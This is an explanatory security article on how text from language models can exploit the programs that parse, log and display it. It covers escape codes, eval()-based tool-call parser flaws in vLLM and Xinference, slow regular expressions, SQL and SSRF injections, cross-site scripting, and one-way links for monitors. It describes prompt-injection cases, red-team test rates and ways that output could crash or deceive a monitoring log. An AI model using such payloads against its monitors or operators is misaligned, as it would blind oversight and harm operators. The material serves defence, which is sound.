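# Parser and log exploits carried by text-only model output

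## How text leaves a model and what reads it

A large language model takes in text and produces more of it, one small piece at a time. Many products connect the model to tools that browse the web, run code or move files, but the model itself only writes text, which other programs read and act on. A text-only model has no such tools, so its output goes to a person or into a record that somebody may open later.

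Text from a model is mostly harmless, but software decodes it, packs it for transport, unpacks it, stores it and draws it on a screen before anyone sees it. Security researchers have been finding flaws in such software for decades, and in many of them the program executed text that it should only have stored or displayed. A *consumer* is any program that reads a model's output after it leaves the model, including the program a person uses to view it. A *payload* is the part of a text that makes a consumer do something its owner did not intend. How much a payload can achieve depends on which characters the model can write and what the consumers do with them.

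### The route of a status message

Suppose a model looks over a company's backups and writes one line about them each night. Tonight's line is `Backup "nightly" finished: 0 errors`.

The model does not handle letters. At each step it computes a probability for every entry in a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are short fragments of text with a number each. A sampler picks one number, adds it to the list and runs the model again, until a number comes up that means the message is over. What leaves the model is therefore a list of integers. A detokeniser looks up each integer and joins the fragments into a string (with byte-level tokenisers the fragments are runs of bytes, which a decoder still has to turn into characters). The message then takes this route:

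| Consumer | What it produces | What it treats as syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Detokeniser | the string `Backup "nightly" finished: 0 errors` | nothing; it looks up numbers |
| Serving software, with its tool-call parser | the API response `{"text": "Backup \"nightly\" finished: 0 errors"}` | the marker that opens a tool call |
| JSON parser in the company's application | the original string again | quotation mark, backslash |
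| Logging library | the log record `02:14 INFO Backup "nightly" finished: 0 errors` | in some libraries, a marker for inserted values |
| Log collector, reading the log file | an entry in a central store | newline, field separators |
| Terminal or web page | a line on an operator's screen | the ESC character in a terminal; `<` and `&` in a web page |

A model calls a tool by writing text in an agreed format, which the serving software recognises. The tool-call parser has to scan messages even when, like this one, they contain no tool call. A text-only deployment may also run that parser, depending on its configuration, but the model's output has the same form either way.

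The quotation marks around *nightly* can cause even a harmless message to fail. JSON, the text format in which most web services exchange data, uses double quotation marks to show where a string begins and ends. The mark is therefore a *metacharacter*, a character that a given consumer treats as syntax rather than content. The serving software puts a backslash before each inner mark so that the JSON parser will treat it as content, which is called *escaping*. If a programmer had assembled the response by hand and left out the backslashes, the parser would have ended the string after the word *Backup*, found an *n* where it needed a comma or a brace, and rejected the whole response. The company would have lost its report even though nobody had attacked the system.

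Escaping also lasts only until the text is parsed, so a string that was safe for one program may be unsafe for the next. A JSON parser removes the backslashes and gives the application the original string. It also restores any *control character*, a non-printing character that instructs a device or program. For example, JSON requires the sender to write the control character ESC (code 27) as six printable characters, `\u001b`, which the parser turns back into ESC. ESC has no effect while stored in a file, but in a terminal it usually starts an *escape sequence*, a run of characters that the terminal interprets as a command instead of displaying.

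Real pipelines also send a single response to several places. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security-training company, tells testers to trace a response to every place it reaches, including the browser, terminal, log viewer, editor pane, email template and database query. Security logging adds more destinations. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to log enough to spot an attack, possibly including the model's full input and output. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* likewise recommends logging prompts, outputs and tool calls. This advice is sound, but it means that text that no tool acts on still passes through a logger, a file and a viewer, which can have flaws too. GCVE's *CWE 150*,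 a page in a public vulnerability database, records such a flaw in the logging library tracing-subscriber. Before version 0.3.20, the library wrote escape sequences from outside input straight to the terminal, where they could clear the screen or change the title bar.

### Commands and content in one channel

Text can trigger actions because many consumers receive commands and content through the same channel and can tell them apart only by metacharacters. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, gives an example from before the internet, the American telephone network, which signalled with a 2600 Hz tone on the same lines that carried callers' voices. Only the operator's machines were supposed to produce that tone, but the network reacted the same way when a customer produced it with a suitable whistle.

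A query in SQL, the standard database language, puts a name between single quotation marks, as in `name = 'Zur Post'`. If the name is Fred's Pizza, the apostrophe ends it early, and the database tries to interpret the rest as part of the command. CERT.at describes this as the difference between quoting a character and saying it. The angle bracket causes the same problem in web pages, as does the dollar sign in command shells. In the C language, the function `printf` reads its first argument as a template in which `%i` means "insert a number here". If a programmer passes outside text as that argument, whoever wrote the text can print stray contents of the program's memory. Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in a Java logging library, is the same kind of flaw.

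Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, without searching for bad strings, by sending the command and the name to the database separately. This is called a parameterised query, and it stops an apostrophe in the name from changing the command. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of break-ins pushed developers towards better defaults.

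He mainly argues that this fix does not work for a language model's *input*. A model has no separate slot for instructions and predicts the next token from all the text so far, so a sentence buried in a document can steer it. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this. Output looks easier to secure, because a JSON parser, a logger or a terminal is an ordinary program with rules that somebody can write down, and its owner can find out which characters count as syntax and neutralise them. If a language model reads the output, though, the input problem returns.

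### Improper output handling

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, covers failures at this point in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. It defines the problem as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs generated by large language models" before other components receive them. OWASP reasons that whoever writes the prompt can shape the output, so an application that forwards the output unchecked gives its users indirect access to the components that receive it.

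OWASP's first rule, which follows from this, is to "treat the model as any other user" and validate its responses before they reach backend functions. Web developers have long treated form fields as untrusted input that may contain anything. The rule extends that assumption to text from the company's own model on the company's own server, which programmers are probably most inclined to trust. OWASP also recommends encoding output for its destination, with HTML encoding for a web page and parameterised queries for a database. The status message shows why this matters, because its backslashes were right for JSON but were gone by the time the string reached the logger.

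OWASP's 2025 entry lists five destinations for model output: a system shell, a browser, a database, a file path and an email template. The worst outcome it lists is *remote code execution*, in which an outsider gets a machine to run instructions of their choosing. OWASP adds that the damage grows when the application gives the model more privileges than users are meant to have.

Loggers and terminals are missing from those five. OWASP's new edition (2026), issued in August 2026, fills part of the gap. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, reports that the entry now explicitly covers terminals and code editors that interpret escape sequences, as well as viewers that automatically fetch resources named in the output. The entry dropped from fifth place to tenth and is now numbered LLM10:2026.

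Neither HackerDNA nor Invicti thinks the risk itself has shrunk. HackerDNA attributes the drop to the problem being well understood and directly fixable, and Invicti to the risks ranked above it becoming more urgent. The ranking is also an imprecise measure, since three quarters of its weight comes from a vote among practitioners and only a quarter from recorded incidents (7,714, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify). The new edition's advice on prompt injection agrees with the older rule. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports the advice as being that developers should assume somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions, and should limit what its outputs can reach.

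MITRE's *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", is an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses that covers a similar problem. It advises analysts to rule out an older, well-known weakness, such as command injection, as the root cause. This is sensible, because a logger that passes escape sequences to a terminal has the same flaw whether a model or a person wrote the text.

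### Where a payload comes from

The best-documented origin of these exploits is *prompt injection*, in which a third party places text in a model's input to steer its output. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a screening model to approve it. To attack a program that reads the model's output, the injected text has to make the model write out the payload. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, a security researcher's post that builds on findings by Leon Derczynski, describes how injected prompts can make applications built on language models emit escape codes that the user's terminal then executes.

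A third party can also send escape codes to the terminal without the model generating them, in which case limiting what the model may write would not help. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) examined servers that connect tools to AI applications through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The security firm tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program, and found that it did not filter escape codes out of the tool descriptions and outputs these servers supply.

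Model output can cause these failures without an attacker. A model asked to summarise a security bulletin may faithfully quote the string that the bulletin warns about, and the downstream program has only the characters from which to tell that this is a quotation. CERT.at compares this to dictating the manual for a dictation program, where the words "delete last word" must appear on the page without the program deleting anything. In one of OWASP's scenarios, also without an attacker, a general-purpose model passes its reply unchecked to an extension with administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. These are illustrations, not case histories. The mechanism is not in doubt, since Fred's Pizza can trigger it with no model involved, but how often models trigger it in practice is much less clear, and neither source gives a figure.

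The remaining possibility is that a model produces a payload on its own, with no third party steering it and no innocent task that called for the text. Evidence on whether this happens would have to come from studies of how models behave. Vulnerability records describe a flaw in the program that reads the text and the text that triggers it, but they seldom include the sender's reason for sending it.

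The owner of a consumer doesn't need to know where a payload came from. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a guide to connecting classified networks with less trusted ones, states that "the source of a threat is unlikely to matter", because the connection should hold up against every kind of sender. Origin matters more for defences further upstream. For example, screening a model's input for hidden instructions won't stop a payload that the model quotes from a bulletin. An accidental payload isn't aimed at any particular consumer, so it does harm only if the consumer that reads it happens to be vulnerable to it.

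### What a one-way link stops

If the text might attack the system that monitors the model, one precaution is a *one-way link*, which carries data from the monitored system to the monitor but not back. The hardware version is called a data diode. In the backup example, it would sit between the log file and the central store. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists central audit and monitoring among the common uses for secure gateways, which often contain a data diode.

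The monitor cannot use the one-way link to send an acknowledgement, an error message or a command to the monitored system, and a payload that compromises the monitor cannot use the link to send anything out. *Diodes* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, explains that incoming and outgoing data now need separate paths, which makes it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to launch an attack and to extract information. The link also prevents probing. Attackers usually have to refine an attempt, which is why David C advises developers to watch for failed calls, but over a one-way link the sender never learns whether the first attempt crashed the parser or did nothing.

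This second loss is smaller when the consumer is common software, because anyone can read the source code of a popular open-source logging library or run a copy of it. The link itself sends nothing back, but if the monitor has another connection, to the internet or to an operator's laptop, a payload may still be able to send data out that way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists malicious software entering by one path so that data can leak out by another as one of the basic threats to these systems.

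The link does not inspect or change the content it carries. OPSWAT, which sells diodes, concedes in *Into the Breach* that a diode "does not inspect the content of what crosses". The backup message arrives exactly as the sender wrote it, and so would a message with an ESC in it. Some gateways add a protocol break, ending the incoming network connection and sending the data on under another protocol. This protects the receiver from malicious network traffic, but on its own it does not change the body of the message.

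This is a serious gap for a monitor, because several kinds of harm need no return path and monitoring can fail without any secret leaking. Text that crashes the log collector leaves the monitor with no logs to read. According to MITRE's entry on control sequences, escape sequences in an operator's terminal can move the cursor, clear the screen and draw fake prompts, and in some terminals they can run code.

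Official guidance therefore adds checks on top of the link. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025) applies to one-way gateways as well as two-way ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) wants a gateway to block everything by default and pass only data that fits a schema of expected traffic, where possible after converting it to a standard format (a design often called transform-and-verify). GCSB also recommends monitoring the volume of data that crosses a diode. A sudden change can reveal a bulk transfer, but is unlikely to reveal a payload short enough to fit in a status line. A human reader at the far end is also a weak safeguard. The ACSC warns that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and the operator reads the backup log through a terminal or a web page, which also has to process the text.

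## Which characters a language model can produce

A model can output an escape sequence only if it can produce the ESC character. That depends on the tokeniser, the program that converts text into token numbers and back. Developers fix the tokeniser's vocabulary before training, and the model can then output only text that some sequence of those tokens spells out, though in practice this rules out very little.

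### Bytes and vocabularies

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, usually in the UTF-8 encoding. UTF-8 uses one byte for each of the 128 ASCII characters (English letters, digits, common punctuation and the oldest control characters) and two to four bytes for every other character. In these longer sequences, the opening bits of the first byte, called the lead byte, give the number of bytes in the character. The remaining bytes, called continuation bytes, all start with the bits 10. The ASCII control character ESC is the single byte 27, or 1B in hexadecimal.

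A byte-level vocabulary starts with 256 tokens, one for each byte. Byte-pair encoding then finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair as a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. It keeps the old tokens after each merge, so the single bytes remain in the final vocabulary (*Fishing for Magikarp*, 2024). In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) count 248,077 tokens in use in the Qwen3.8 vocabulary, including all 256 single bytes.

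Other vocabularies consist of whole characters and strings of characters, with single-byte tokens as a fallback for characters the designers left out. Gemma 3, for example, needs three of these tokens to write a many-eyed letter O known from one fifteenth-century manuscript. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and classifies the tokenisers of ten model families, including OpenAI's, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. All ten use either a byte-level vocabulary or byte fallback, and both can spell any Unicode text, including ESC.

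With byte fallback, one character may have two token numbers. According to *Fishing for Magikarp*, the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral vocabularies contain byte tokens that duplicate ordinary ASCII characters. The tokeniser never uses these duplicates to encode text, but the model could still output one. Banning a character by token number therefore requires banning both numbers.

How likely a model is to write a given byte depends largely on its training. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much training each token had received in four open models, using the numbers that each model stores for each token. Training moves these numbers away from their starting values, so entries that no text uses provide a baseline. In Qwen3.8-27B, the unused entries had a typical size of 0.23, against 0.93 for ordinary tokens. In all four models, exactly 13 byte tokens were at the baseline: C0, C1 and F5 to FF,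 the bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8.

Control characters do occur in real text, but *Fishing for Magikarp* reports that all the ASCII ones except newline appear untrained in GPT-2, from 2019. Newer models have probably had more exposure to them through code. Zhang and colleagues ran public GitHub code through Qwen's tokeniser and found that 39% of the characters it had to split into bytes were non-ASCII control characters, with codes 128 to 159. Most came from files that had been decoded with the wrong character set. Some terminals accept one of these codes as the start of an escape sequence, so a filter that checks only for ESC may not be enough.

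### Reserved tokens

Vocabularies also include special tokens that stand for events in a conversation, such as the end of a message or the start of a tool call. Developers often keep spare special tokens, and MiniCPM5-2B has 478. Serving software usually strips special tokens from the text it passes on. However, a model can spell out a special token's name in ordinary letters, which this step would not normally remove. A tool-call parser that searches the finished text for that name could then treat the letters as the special token.

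*Back to Bytes* (2025) proposes a tokeniser whose vocabulary is only the 256 bytes, which leaves no room for extra markers. It reuses ASCII control characters as markers because they should not occur in natural text, and ESC marks the end of a tool call. The model in such a system would routinely write ESC, and a serving program that did not remove it would pass it to the log.

### What the decoder does with invalid bytes

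A model that writes single bytes can write them in an order that forms no character. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary containing a token that is not valid UTF-8 by itself lets a model produce invalid UTF-8, because the model can output that token alone. Both kinds of vocabulary contain such tokens.

Models also produce invalid bytes by accident, mostly with rare characters. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a 355-million-parameter model on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, then gave it the first two bytes of a character with no other context. On a scale that gives partial credit for unfinished characters, its continuations scored 96% for common characters and 87% for characters absent from the training data. Large commercial models presumably do much better. The researchers also hypothesize that an attacker could provoke streams of invalid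 bytes with carefully chosen input.

A decoder can handle invalid bytes by rejecting the text, dropping the bytes or replacing them. Firestone and colleagues report that deployed tokenisers replace them with the character U+FFFD, the question mark in a black diamond seen on garbled web pages. The table gives the result for a few short outputs.

| Bytes from the model | What they are | Text that the consumer receives |
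|---|---|---|
| 41 | the letter A | A |
| C1 81 | an overlong spelling of A | two replacement characters |
| E2 88 | the first two bytes of ∀, with the third missing | one replacement character |
| 1B | ESC | ESC, unchanged |
| C2 85 | a control character from the second block | the same control character |

An overlong encoding uses more bytes than a character needs. Attackers have used such encodings to get a character past a filter that looked only for the normal byte, relying on a lenient decoder further along to restore it. This doesn't work when a model's output goes through a decoder that replaces invalid bytes, because the consumer receives only replacement characters. Overlong encodings are also hard for a model to produce, since the two-byte ones need C0 or C1, which are among the 13 untrained bytes. ESC doesn't need an overlong encoding, because it is a valid character and the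 decoder passes it on as it would a letter.

Dropping invalid bytes is riskier than replacing them. Suppose a filter searches for the word `shutdown` and the model has written `shut`, the byte FF and `down`. The filter finds no match, but if a later decoder drops the FF, the text becomes `shutdown`. The Unicode standard, which Firestone and colleagues quote, strongly discourages silent dropping for this reason.

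Rejecting the text avoids that problem but can stop the program. The detokeniser published in *Back to Bytes* calls Python's standard UTF-8 decoder, which by default raises an error on invalid input, and the calling program has to catch it. Even valid text can cause a failure if a program checks it too early. SynCode, a tool that restricts a model's output to a given grammar, used to check the output as characters even when the model had written only part of one. Firestone and colleagues asked for a single emoji in reply to each of 100 tweets, and version 0.2.0 crashed every time. They rewrote the tool to check bytes, and version 0.3.0 never crashed.

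Replacing invalid bytes also destroys evidence. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.8-27B converted by its developers to write one byte at a time, with a guard that blocked invalid bytes. Because of a scheduling bug, the guard ran one step late and blocked correct bytes, so the model's Chinese came out almost entirely as replacement characters. For a while, the developers believed the model had never learned to write Chinese. Someone reading a monitoring log would also have difficulty identifying the cause, because a row of replacement characters could come from a rare script, a software bug or an attempted exploit, and the original bytes are gone.

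### Raw and written-out control characters

A model can output ESC as the raw character or write it out in printable characters, such as `\u001b` in JSON or `\x1b` and `\033` in other notations. Mindgard, a security vendor, gives the harmless example `\u001b[5mBlinking Text\u001b[0m`. A terminal that receives exactly those characters displays them as written, without making the text blink.

The written-out form becomes dangerous when a later program decodes it. Serving software that builds JSON correctly doubles the backslash, so it sends the model's `\u001b` as `\\u001b`. The first JSON parser removes one backslash and returns the six printable characters. Decoding the string again produces a raw ESC character.

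Many applications decode a model's output twice by design. They ask the model to write its answer as JSON, then parse once to unpack the server's response and again to read the answer inside it. If a field in that answer contains `\u001b`, the second parser correctly turns it into ESC (code 27). A filter that searched for code 27 before the second parse would have found nothing, because the text still held the six printable characters `\u001b`. Restricting the model to printable characters fails for the same reason, so the check for control characters has to come after the last decoding step.

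The same distinction applies to invisible Unicode characters. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) includes a test in which a model must return a string with invisible characters inside a JSON field. The test scores answers that preserve the raw characters separately from answers that write them out as codes.

### Evidence that models write ESC

In 2024 Leon Derczynski, a researcher at NVIDIA, reported that many language models can emit the escape character (ESC). Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, followed up within a week. He found that prompting a model to produce control characters directly works well, though it sometimes took him several tries in demonstrations. Letting the model run code that prints the characters is more reliable, but a text-only model cannot do this. Rehberger had already needed this method for obscure Unicode characters, which Google's Gemini could not reliably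 write unaided.

Rehberger noticed that models can also read control characters. An attacker can therefore put a finished escape sequence in a document and have the model repeat it, which Rehberger found much more reliable than describing the sequence and hoping that the model assembles it correctly. He wrote a small command-line program that sent a file to a preview version of GPT-4o and printed the reply. When he asked for a summary of a file containing hidden instructions, the reply made his terminal beep and show coloured, flashing text. Because he wrote the program himself and left the output unfiltered, the demonstration shows what the model can do but not how many real products are exposed.

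Derczynski's finding also became a standard test in garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) explain that garak pairs probes, which send prompts meant to provoke a certain behaviour, with detectors, which search the responses for it. They consider ordinary content-safety classifiers a poor substitute for these detectors, because developers train the classifiers on offensive or criminal material that includes few technical payloads.

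Of garak's three probes for escape sequences, AnsiRaw tries to get a model to output the raw characters, and AnsiEscaped tries to get it to output the written-out form. The scanner places AnsiRaw in its first tier and AnsiEscaped in its third, presumably because the written-out form does nothing until another program decodes it.

The third probe, AnsiRawTokenizerHF, searches the vocabulary for tokens that contain escape sequences, without prompting the model. It works only with models loaded through the Hugging Face library and is off by default. It records every risky token as a failure and adds one harmless token as a pass, so the share of passes is

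score = 1 / (risky tokens + 1).

A vocabulary with no risky tokens scores 1/(0 + 1) = 1, or 100%. One risky token halves the score to 50%, and three reduce it to 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25, or 25%. The score is a weaker measure of what the model can write, because a model can build an escape sequence out of several shorter tokens, beginning with the single byte 1B, even if no token contains the whole sequence.

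### How often models do it

AVID (2026), a public database of weaknesses in AI systems, published a few measurements of three open-weight models on the two prompting probes in February and March 2026.

| Model | Developer | Form tested | Responses flagged | Rate | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | Moonshot AI | raw | 6 of 58 | 10% | AVID R0126 |
| rnj-1-instruct | Essential AI | raw | 12 of 58 | 21% | AVID R0640 |
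| gemma-3n-E4B-it | Google | raw | 19 of 58 | 33% | AVID R0453 |
| rnj-1-instruct | Essential AI | written out | 36 of 51 | 71% | AVID R0639 |

All three models sometimes wrote raw control characters, but the samples are small. If the 58 responses are independent, a 95% confidence interval for Kimi's rate runs from about 5% to 21%. The much higher rate for the written-out form is unsurprising, because that form is printable, common in programming manuals, and appropriate when a model explains how to colour terminal text.

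These rates come from prompts designed to elicit the codes, so they don't measure how often ESC will appear in an operator's nightly backup reports. That rate is probably far lower, but nobody seems to have published it, or results from these probes for the leading commercial models of late 2026.

Evidence about invisible characters is even thinner. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) hid instructions in invisible Unicode and found that five models followed them at most 17% of the time when they had no tools. This measures how models respond to hidden text in their input, but there appears to be no published rate for how often they write invisible characters in ordinary use.

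## Applications that turn model text into calls, queries and web pages

A payload can work without ESC or any other unusual character. Many applications build function calls, database queries or web pages from the words and punctuation a model writes, and carelessly written ones run that text as code. The first program on the output's path that can run it this way is the tool-call parser in the serving software.

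### Tool-call parsers that ran model text as code

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, has separate parsers for the formats in which different models write tool calls. In the format of Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model, the model writes a marker with the function's name and then puts each argument between two more markers. The parser finds the markers, cuts out the arguments and repackages them as JSON for the application.

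The arguments arrive as text, but a function may need a number or a list, so the application's request describes each tool and the type of each argument, and the parser converts the text to that type. When the parser did not recognise the type, it passed the text to `eval()`, a Python function that runs a string as code and returns the result. The programmers presumably used `eval()` because it converts text such as `[1, 2]` to a list. However, it also runs expressions that open files or start other programs, with the server's permissions.

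This flaw is CVE-2025-9141 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. According to *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, it applies only when the operator has enabled tool calling and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the argument's type is undefined or unrecognised.

The third condition was easier to meet than it sounds. In the code that vLLM published before the fix, the parser's list of recognised types omitted `array`, the standard name for a list in tool descriptions, so the parser passed list arguments straight to `eval()`. It did the same with an `object` argument, which holds named fields, if the argument's text was not valid JSON. Arguments with no declared type were safe because the parser treated them as strings.

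An application could not protect the server by refusing to carry out the call, because the parser ran the text before the application received anything. The model could trigger the flaw without producing a special token, because if the parser found no marker for the start of a tool call, it searched the whole message for the function marker, which the model could write in ordinary letters. Requests without tool descriptions were safe from this flaw because they declared no types, so the parser left every argument as text.

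OSV lists a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw as important rather than critical because the attacker needs a valid login. The attacker can then send a request that declares a list argument and asks the model to fill it with code. The login may be less of a barrier than the rating implies, because if an application already offers a tool with a list argument, a prompt injection in a document could in principle make the model write the same text.

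The flaw affected vLLM versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (21 August 2025) lists 0.10.1.1 as the fixed version. The corrected code first tries to parse lists and objects as JSON, then falls back on `ast.literal_eval()`, a Python function that accepts only written-out values such as numbers, strings and lists. It still converts `[1, 2]` to a list but leaves `6*7` as text.

A year later, the same mistake was reported in Xinference, another program for serving models. *CVE-2026-61539* (2026), from Croatia's computer emergency response team (CERT.hr), describes how Xinference passed tool calls in the Llama 3 format to `eval()`. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10, partly because an attacker needs no login. Version 2.7.0 fixes it.

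Another of vLLM's parsers, for models that write tool calls in Python syntax, reads the text without running it. It turns the text into a syntax tree and checks that the tree contains only a list of function calls. This strict parsing can lose legitimate calls, because models often put a real line break inside an argument, which is invalid Python, and a single NUL character (code 0) makes Python's parser reject the entire text. Newer vLLM code therefore escapes these characters inside strings before parsing.

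### A pattern that could stall the server

A payload can also disable a parser without running any code. vLLM's parser for Python-style calls compares the message with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, before building a syntax tree. In CVE-2025-48887, a short message could keep that comparison running for minutes.

The much smaller pattern `(a+)+b` has the same weakness. Here `a+` matches one or more letters a, the second plus sign allows any number of such groups in a row, and a b must follow. The text `aaa` has no b, so the match must fail, but a simple matching program finds this out only after trying every way of dividing the letters into groups. There are four ways:

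- `aaa`
- `aa`, `a`
- `a`, `aa`
- `a`, `a`, `a`

A run of n letters can be divided into groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, because each of the n − 1 gaps between letters either separates two groups or does not. Every extra letter doubles the work. Ten letters can be divided in 512 ways, and thirty in more than 500 million.

vLLM's pattern put repeated arguments inside repeated function calls, so the program could divide the same text in many ways. OSV's *GHSA-w6q7-j642-7c25* (2025) includes timings for a crafted message of increasing length. At 54 characters the comparison took 0.025 seconds, at 86 it took 13 seconds, and at 102 it took 319 seconds. From 38 characters upwards, each additional 16 multiplied the time by between 20 and 26, so a message of 134 characters would take roughly two days. The server meanwhile holds on to the GPU memory reserved for that request, and may run out of it.

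The crafted message contained only letters, common punctuation and tabs. A filter that looked for ESC would have let it through.

NVD's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025), in the US government's vulnerability database, lists vLLM versions from 0.6.4 up to but not including 0.9.0 as affected. According to OSV, the patch reduced the growth in parsing time from exponential to quadratic, so doubling the input length roughly quadruples the time, but the pattern may still cause trouble. Later vLLM code still contains the same pattern but stops the comparison after a time limit. When that happens, it treats the message as ordinary text and, if debug logging is on, writes the whole message to the log. OSV's *CVE-2025-71379* (2026) describes similar slow patterns elsewhere in vLLM, including one in another tool-call parser.

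### Queries, templates and web addresses

Parameterised queries protect a database when the application inserts a model's text as a value. But some applications let the model write the whole query, which leaves no fixed command to keep separate from the value. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, discuss a chatbot from an earlier study that had permission to run any query on any table. When a user asked in plain English for everything in the users table, the model wrote `SELECT * FROM users`, and the database ran it. Escaping would not have helped, because the query was valid and contained no stray metacharacters. The researchers recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a check that parses each query and rejects destructive ones.

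Even a harmless-looking value can expose data if the application doesn't check who is asking. In another reported case, a shop's chatbot took order numbers from the conversation and looked them up without checking that the customer had placed the order. Each number was a fixed set of letters and six digits, so anyone could guess one and obtain another customer's email and delivery addresses, even if the model had been restricted to letters and digits.

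Some programs repeat the `eval()` mistake in other languages by running model text as code. Jinja2, which fills in web page and email templates, evaluates expressions between double braces, so `{{ 6*7 }}` produces 42. One application used the model's reply as the template when it should have inserted the reply into a fixed template as a value. In CVE-2025-5277, a server that connected models to Amazon's cloud tools passed model text to a command shell, where a semicolon could start a second command.

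Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to fetch an address the outsider can't reach. They built TicketOracle, a concert website with a chatbot whose only tool fetches a web address and returns the response. An administrative interface on the same machine accepts requests only from that machine, so outsiders can't reach it. The chatbot's tool can, because the researchers deliberately left it unrestricted.

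In four of the five scenarios, the attacker gives the chatbot an internal address directly, to find out whether a network port is open, read user records, delete a user or event, or make a change through an address that returns an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker plants an instruction in a concert review, which the chatbot reads when someone else asks about the concert. The researchers ran each attack ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

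| Model | Probe a port | Read records | Delete data | Empty reply | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

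Overall, 143 of the 280 direct attacks (51%) succeeded, but the success rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on the same website. Oddly, GPT-oss and Gemini both deleted data every time, even though GPT-oss never gave out user records and Gemini refused to probe a port.

These figures are less precise than they look, because the ten trials ran one after another in a single conversation and an early answer may have influenced later ones. Claude's refusals, for instance, became shorter and firmer as the conversation went on. The trials are therefore closer to one long test per model than to ten independent ones.

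The researchers also tried a stricter prompt with an allow-list, which accepts only what it names. This prompt stopped all the direct attacks. The planted review's successes fell from 5 in 10 to none on GPT-oss but rose from 6 to 10 on Llama. The stricter prompt may not have caused the increase on Llama, because the researchers also added to the review a false notice that the allow-list now included the internal address. The allow-list was only text in the prompt, so other text could lead the model to ignore it.

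An application can enforce the same rule in code. The model supplies a concert name, and the application checks the name and builds the address itself. The operator can also block the chatbot's server from contacting internal addresses, which works whatever the model writes.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the model usually gives an attacker a way to reach an existing flaw rather than creating one. Their experiment cannot test this because they built the flaw into it, but their documented cases support it. The order lookup and the Jinja2 template would be just as unsafe if a person had typed the text. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), also describes models as intermediaries that spread old web flaws. The parsers in vLLM and Xinference are a partial exception because nobody would have written them without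 language models, though running outside text through `eval()` is a much older mistake.

### Web pages and log dashboards

In a web page, angle brackets mark formatting, scripts and references to other files. If an application inserts a model's message without escaping it, the browser treats any markup in the message as part of the page. `Backup <b>nightly</b> finished: 0 errors` would display one word in bold. But markup can also contain a script, which the browser runs with the same access as the page's own scripts. This attack is called cross-site scripting.

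Johann Rehberger demonstrated script injection through model output on DeepSeek's chat page in 2024. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how he wrote markup containing a script in Base64, an encoding that uses mostly letters and digits, and asked the model to decode it and print only the result. The page rendered the reply as markup, and the script could read the token that kept the user logged in. A filter that searched the prompt for angle brackets would have found none, because they first appeared in the model's output. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, CVE-2024-1602, in the chat interface LoLLMs WebUI.

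In a chat, a script in the model's output usually runs in the browser of the person who wrote the prompt. If the output is logged, the script can stay in storage until an operator opens it in a log viewer. It then runs under the operator's login, which probably has wider permissions.

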